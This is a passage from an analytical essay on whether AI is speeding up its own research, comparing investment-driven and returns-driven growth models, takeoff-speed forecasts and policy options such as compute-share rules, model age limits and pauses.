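AI research may benefit more, because a laboratory doesn't have to find customers for an internal experiment, though it still has to choose which experiments are worth running. Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement by comparing its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's decisions beat the researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, while those of Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. If the test reflects real research choices, its results matter more for the loop than lines of code do, because this judgement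 would otherwise be left to people and slow the rest of the research.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Amodei claims that AI is already speeding up progress by helping to build its successors. Naam accepts that AI helps, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

That seems much more pessimistic than the estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, whose 9% is within a factor of two of their 15% threshold. But most of the difference disappears if staff are only a third of research inputs. A two- to fourfold gain in staff productivity then gives a loop strength of 0.09 to 0.19, which is 5 to 11 times too weak.

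Naam's range is also compatible with Amodei's claim. In steady growth, a loop of strength 0.1 to 0.2 makes algorithmic progress 11% to 25% faster than outside inputs alone would. That would be a real acceleration, though it would not be visible in the index. At a strength of 0.56, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as with outside inputs alone, but it would still fade if those inputs stopped growing.

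Naam relies heavily on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the result for July alone was similar. By contrast, METR estimated that Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR's three-hour coding tasks.

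Short horizons are a serious obstacle to full autonomy. If a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of success, and one failure ruins it, the AI finishes only 11% of such projects by itself. People currently notice and correct many of these failures.

But research can speed up long before AI works alone. A researcher who has to step in once an hour may still get much more done than before. METR criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility, and the objection applies to Naam's argument too. The flat horizon is also hard to interpret, because researchers probably give better models harder tasks. The success rate could then stay the same even as the models contribute more.

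There are theoretical arguments on both sides. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems within a few years. Persistence helps in both fields, but checking a proof costs much less than testing an idea that needs a large training run.

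### The acceleration inside Anthropic

The best evidence for a stronger loop comes from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The scores of Anthropic's models rose in a straight line until Mythos Preview in April 2026, which scored about 8 points more than a model from two months earlier. At the old pace, a gain that size took about six months.

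The size of the acceleration depends on where the line bends. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the bend is at Claude Opus 4.5, or from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at the next model, Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that Mythos was a single data point. It might also reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain.

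A later METR report, which drew on Anthropic's unpublished data, answers part of this objection. Noahpinion quotes METR as saying it could "confidently determine" that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration of late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Progress sped up without a matching change in one of its main purchased inputs, which is evidence that a smooth trend can't provide. Other purchases could still have caused the speedup, since a laboratory can also accelerate by hiring more researchers, paying for better data or running more experiments. METR's 80% is a guess about how much these contributed.

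If the guess applies to the lower estimate of the acceleration, AI added almost 11 points a year. Growth without it would have been about 18 points a year instead of 28.8, so AI would have made Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it has found no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI.

Even this is more than the productivity figures imply. If larger training runs still supplied about 10 points a year, AI must have made the rest of the progress 2.3 times as fast. A fourfold gain in staff productivity would achieve that only if labour made up about 60% of research inputs, nearly twice the share in the cost data. AI may also save computing power by choosing better experiments, or the acceleration may be partly noise. Computation might also affect scores on Anthropic's scale differently from scores on the public index.

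The report led several forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but questions why a few points on Anthropic's graph would change anyone's forecast so much, when the AI labs had been describing a similar pace for months.

The acceleration also happened while Anthropic's staff, chips and revenue were growing. It suggests that AI now contributes substantially to progress at one laboratory, but doesn't establish whether that contribution would continue if outside inputs stopped. Todd argues that Anthropic's revenue grew unusually fast while the company was catching up with OpenAI, and may slow to the industry's pace now that it has caught up. The same could be true of its models' capabilities, which would explain why the public index shows no comparable jump.

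Laboratories could settle much of this with information they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and how much computation they used to train recent models. They also propose experiments that give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. A laboratory could measure the loop itself by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams and comparing their research with that of teams still using the old one.

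## What the choice of model changes before takeoff

Two forecasters who accept the same data for 2026 can expect very different amounts of progress by 2030. Much depends on whether spending on chips slows before or after AI takes over most AI research.

### Three cases from one formula

The steady-growth formula for a partly automated laboratory shows how much the order matters. In every case below, r is 1.25 and the number of researchers grows 23% a year. The last column gives the time needed to cross Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude at each case's steady growth rate.

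| Case | Automated share f | Physical compute | Software | Effective compute | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases keep growing | 0.25 | 60% | 59% | 119% | 8 years |
| Chip purchases slow early | 0.25 | 10% | 36% | 46% | 20 years |
| Chip purchases slow after automation | 0.7 | 10% | 139% | 149% | 6 years |

The last two laboratories buy chips at the same rate, but one progresses more than three times as fast. A forecaster who expects spending to reach its limit before automation arrives will predict decades of gradual improvement, but if automation is expected first, the limit may have little effect on the forecast.

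But the automated laboratory still depends on outside inputs. If its stock of chips had kept growing at 60%, its effective compute would be growing at about 550%. The slowdown therefore cuts its growth by almost three quarters, compared with about three fifths for the less automated laboratory. Slower spending reduces growth by a larger proportion as automation rises, until r·f reaches 1 and software can accelerate without outside inputs.

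These are long-run rates, and growth takes time to reach them because cumulative research adjusts slowly. If purchases slow early, growth drops at once from 119% to 69% and reaches 54% after four years. In the late slowdown, if f rises from 0.25 to 0.7 over four years while chips keep growing at 60%, effective compute is growing at about 129% when the limit arrives, and the rate rises slowly from there. The order of events matters almost as much with this delay included as it does in the table.

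The late case also assumes that AI can make up for whatever people don't do. With Davidson's preferred bottleneck (ρ = −0.5) and an AI that does 100 times as much work per task as a person, the 149% falls to about 44%, which is no better than the case in which purchases slow early. So a laboratory could automate 70% of its research and still be stuck when purchases slow, if the remaining 30% is hard enough.

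### Forecasts in which compute runs short

The clearest investment-driven forecast comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that algorithms improve only through experiments, and that computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference. If C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, then

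time horizon = F(A × C), and so growth of time horizon = γ·(1 + r)·growth of compute.

Here γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute. The second equation holds if γ is constant and if training and experiments keep their shares of total compute. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope, with γ at about 0.45, fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude. At that value, ten times the compute makes the time horizon almost three times as long. But the curve flattened somewhat at the top, and two families are not much evidence.

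They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. If γ declines as models grow, even the week-long milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two.

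Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption rules out a software-only explosion. Adding human researchers hardly changes the forecast, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. But their calculation leaves out AI researchers, the input that distinguishes the two growth models.

The slowdown in the forecast starts in 2028, which may also be too late to affect the forecast's own example of month-long tasks. METR's best estimates of the time horizons of early-2026 models are around 16 hours, and a working month is about 167 hours, only 3.4 doublings away. At the recent pace of about one doubling every four months, AI would reach month-long tasks around mid-2027. The slowdown could still delay the longer tasks that full automation of research would require.

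The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for different reasons. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argued that laboratories get poor value from scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Most of the benefit comes from letting the model think for longer, which the laboratory has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Meanwhile, the older method of training larger models on more text had stalled.

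In February 2026, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord forecast a small slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. He expected this delay partly because laboratories could still increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and probably tenfold again after that. Scores on benchmarks that ignore cost might also keep rising while the cost of each answer rose steeply. Because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, he thinks benchmarks now overstate progress on other work.

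In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord still thought that transformative AI was likely a decade away and that AI self-improvement might not work. He also considers self-improvement unusually dangerous if it does work.

A reply to Ord, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, points out that progress would continue even if investment stayed at a fixed share of GDP. With algorithms improving about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. But this assumes that the threefold gain doesn't depend on spending. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if growth in physical compute slows from 4.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress falls from threefold to about 1.3-fold a year, and a tenfold gain in effective compute takes four years. So Ord and his critic mostly disagree about whether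 algorithmic progress depends on increased spending.

### Forecasts that extrapolate AI's help with coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from how much AI already speeds up the people developing it. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which is an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

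Their preferred method uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the gain, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The table shows the results of this rule for other inputs, starting from the date of the update, 16 August 2026. An uplift of 1.04 is Kokotajlo's approximate lower bound, and 4 is the average answer in Anthropic's staff survey. Based on Anthropic's surveys alone, the doubling time would be about 3.5 months.

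| Present uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 13 months | March 2031 |

The last row shows how an early compute slowdown could change the date. Lifland and colleagues think the gain grows roughly exponentially with the logarithm of effective compute. If growth in effective compute slows from 119% to 46% a year, as in the first two cases above, the gain doubles every 13 months instead of every five. That delays the date by almost three years, slightly more than the whole disagreement about how much AI helps today would move it.

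Their full model takes separate forecasts of compute and staff as inputs and simulates AI speeding up research as it automates more tasks, so it combines both growth models rather than simply continuing the trend. The latest version also includes the training run that has to happen before a better algorithm improves the leading AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Another method uses the leading developer's revenue as a measure of capability. Revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. If the index rises more slowly because fewer data centres are built, forecast revenue also grows more slowly. The method could mislead if revenue grows because a company devotes more of its chips to customers. Lifland and colleagues allow for such changes by assuming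 that revenue will soon grow only five- to sevenfold a year.

Kokotajlo found it striking that he got about the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he chose the parameters for each method himself, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Halstead thinks the model is overconfident and lowers its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

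All these forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government restrictions or voluntary pauses. Someone deciding whether to impose a restriction can therefore use them as the baseline, but an estimate of the most likely date also has to account for the chance of a slowdown.

Published forecasts place the spending limit and the automation of AI research close together. In OpenAI's projections, compute growth slows after 2028, although Halstead now expects more capital spending than the model's December 2025 inputs imply. In its 2026 policy report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate the work fully by 2028, and cites a simple METR forecast of over 99% automation by 2032. Automation by 2028 would come before most of the slowdown, whereas if it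 took until 2032, laboratories would first have to get through several years of slower compute growth.

### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

Ege Erdil, who described AI output replacing human spending in *hyperbolic takeoff*, has since become much more doubtful about fast progress before AGI. His *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he defended a similar date, 2045, and Tamay Besiroglu suggested one about five years earlier.

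Besiroglu's argument depends on how much compute each major advance has needed. Over about ten years, training compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI gained roughly three broad abilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. That is about one ability for every three orders of magnitude. AI may still lack several others, such as staying coherent over long projects, acting autonomously and fully understanding images and sound. But Besiroglu thinks compute can grow only another three or four orders of magnitude before it takes a substantial share of world output.

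If each missing ability needs another three orders of magnitude, the remaining growth is enough for one of them, or slightly more. The rest would require cheaper chips, better algorithms or a larger economy. This investment-driven forecast for the pre-takeoff period relies on a rough count of the missing abilities. Someone who thinks long-term coherence and autonomy are one ability, or that AI has gained most of both since 2025, would reach a much earlier date with the same method.

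Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless expect the economy to double every year once AI can do the work. Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He expects AI to be one part of a similarly broad change.

In their view, returns eventually drive growth, but mainly through the commercial loop that *GATE* models rather than through AI research. That loop can start only after AI has become useful across many kinds of work. Rejecting the software explosion is therefore a reason to expect a long period before takeoff, but not a reason to expect a limit on growth afterwards.

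Besiroglu also said that one thing that would change his mind is an AI that could download a new video game and play it to the end, without guides or earlier versions to learn from. He wouldn't change his view much if OpenAI reached $100 billion in revenue, but he would at around $500 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue in 2026 annualises to $46 billion, so revenue alone probably wouldn't have persuaded him yet.

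### Earlier or faster

In Davidson's model, an earlier AGI can come with a slower takeoff, contrary to a common assumption. If the training requirement for AGI is held fixed, takeoff is slow when much weaker AI can already do a good share of the work. That weaker AI arrives sooner and starts to speed up research sooner, so AGI arrives sooner too. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson finds that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years.

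The relation reverses if the requirement changes. At his median requirement of 10^36 operations, Davidson gives a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year. If he lowers the requirement to about 10^31, AGI comes sooner and that chance rises to 40%. This is because the gap between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it is less likely to be wide if AGI is easier to reach.

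A later AGI also means a faster takeoff in Erdil's older model, but only because the economy is larger by then. Erdil assumes that AI contributes nothing to research before AGI, so starting automation earlier can't make AGI arrive sooner. His result would weaken if the extra wealth had gone into chips before AGI.

This raises the question of whether developers should scale up early. Doing so uses up the room for a sudden jump in the size of training runs, so the crossing takes 9.6 years instead of 7.5 when investment alone drives growth.

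Scaling up early doesn't postpone AGI, however. If AIs do no research, the date on which someone can afford the final training run depends on chip output, chip quality, software and the maximum share. That date is the same whether developers scale up early or late, as long as they reach the maximum share before then. With an early scale-up, AI just reaches the 20% mark about two years sooner, so two years of the pre-takeoff period become part of takeoff.

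Once AI helps with research, early scaling has the drawback of bringing AGI forward, because AI reaches the 20% mark sooner and so starts to speed up software and chip design sooner. Impressive models may also attract money for more chip factories. Early scaling therefore makes takeoff more gradual but also earlier, especially if the research loop is strong.

How developers scale up also matters. Moving existing chips into one training run uses up slack, but building more chips creates a different kind, because those chips can later run AI researchers. Davidson estimates that if AGI arrives after 2035, there may be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI, and developers could use that computing power in place of some training.

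The *Takeoff speeds report* gives several reasons to prefer a slower takeoff. Clear evidence of danger would have more time to appear before it was too late to act. Researchers would have longer to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but are still safe. And AI would have time to spread, so one company or country would be less likely to gain overwhelming power. An earlier start would offset some of these benefits, because institutions would have fewer years to prepare.

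### What to watch

If growth is investment-driven, a slowdown can show up in chip orders, data-centre construction and companies' borrowing terms years before it affects the models. The most useful single figure would be the share of available chips that goes into the largest training run. If that share is still rising quickly, capability growth will probably slow when the share stops rising.

If growth is returns-driven, purchases are much less useful for predicting the near future. The important evidence is then how much faster researchers work with AI, how often they have to step in, and whether progress outpaces the growth of compute and staff. According to a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), good uplift studies are a better guide than the time-horizon trend. The comment also suggests watching for the point at which AI coding revenue is about to exceed the combined income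 of all software engineers.

Most of this information belongs to the laboratories. IFP asks them to publish, among other things:

- how much compute they use for experiments that AI designed and for experiments that people designed,
- how often a person reviews or corrects each kind of task,
- how much better their internal models are than the public ones.

IFP wants companies to share these figures voluntarily and would reserve legal mandates for information about risk management. Voluntary sharing may not work, because a laboratory whose research loop was becoming strong would have the most to lose commercially by disclosing it.

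Economic growth would be a late signal in either model. Davidson warns that dangerous capabilities could exist long before they affect GDP. Since 1913, no doubling of world output has been twice as fast as the one before. His best guess is that a couple of doublings during takeoff will each be three or four times as fast as the one before. By the time anyone could measure the first of these, AI might already be doing most research.

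### Limits on money, chips and models

A limit on new spending leaves every existing chip running, so it comes too late to stop the acceleration once r·f is above 1.

Taking chips away from research has a different effect. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests the government could require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% to do safety research that they publish. Only 5% would remain for making AI more capable, though the authors assume that the safety research would contribute about as much again.

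Suppose such a rule left a laboratory with a tenth of the chips it had used for research. Under the multiplication formula, its research input would fall to 0.1^f of its former level, which is 56% when f is 0.25 and 20% when f is 0.7. An automated laboratory is therefore more vulnerable to losing the chips it already has, although it is less vulnerable to a halt in new purchases once its loop sustains itself. The formula leaves out experiments. If they are the main bottleneck, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the rule would also severely slow a laboratory of human researchers.

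The project also proposes a minimum age for the models that do the research. For example, companies could use AI in research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. When effective compute grows at 46% a year, a nine-month-old model has 71% of the effective compute of a new one. At 149% it has 33%, and at 550% it has less than 2%. The rule therefore has little effect if the research loop is weak and a large effect if it is strong. It would also prevent growth from diverging in finite time, because research in any nine-month period would rely on AI that already existed when the period began.

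The project estimates that the proposed fixed share of compute would gain most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, while the proposed age limit would slow progress more at high ones. The project favors having the extra time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety. An age limit is harder to enforce, though, because auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as research.

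A complete pause stops progress in both growth models, but its lasting effect differs. If a developer stops all training and research for a year but keeps receiving chips, it can use the new chips as soon as it resumes, so it loses only the software progress. With chips growing at 60% and f at 0.25, that loss amounts to about six months of progress at its earlier pace. In the late-slowdown case, software supplies nearly all the growth, so the same pause sets the developer back about 11 months.

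A pause such as OpenAI's in 2026 delays new models, but the developer's stock of chips can keep growing. The AI Futures Project worries that under longer international agreements, a large stock of unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. A spending limit avoids this problem because it keeps the stock of chips from growing.

Competition limits how long one country can hold back. The project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. Its authors are confident that aggressive restrictions would be worthwhile by the time an Automated Coder exists, but they disagree about whether to start now. Their median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. Starting earlier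 delays the Automated Coder more than it lengthens the takeoff that follows.

Governments can choose a rule before settling which growth model is right. An age limit has little effect unless AI research labour becomes powerful, so people who doubt that this will happen can accept the limit without giving up much. IFP similarly proposes agreeing on thresholds in advance and moving computing power and staff away from the riskiest automated research only if AI crosses them. Someone would still have to measure whether AI has crossed the thresholds, and the laboratories hold most of the data.
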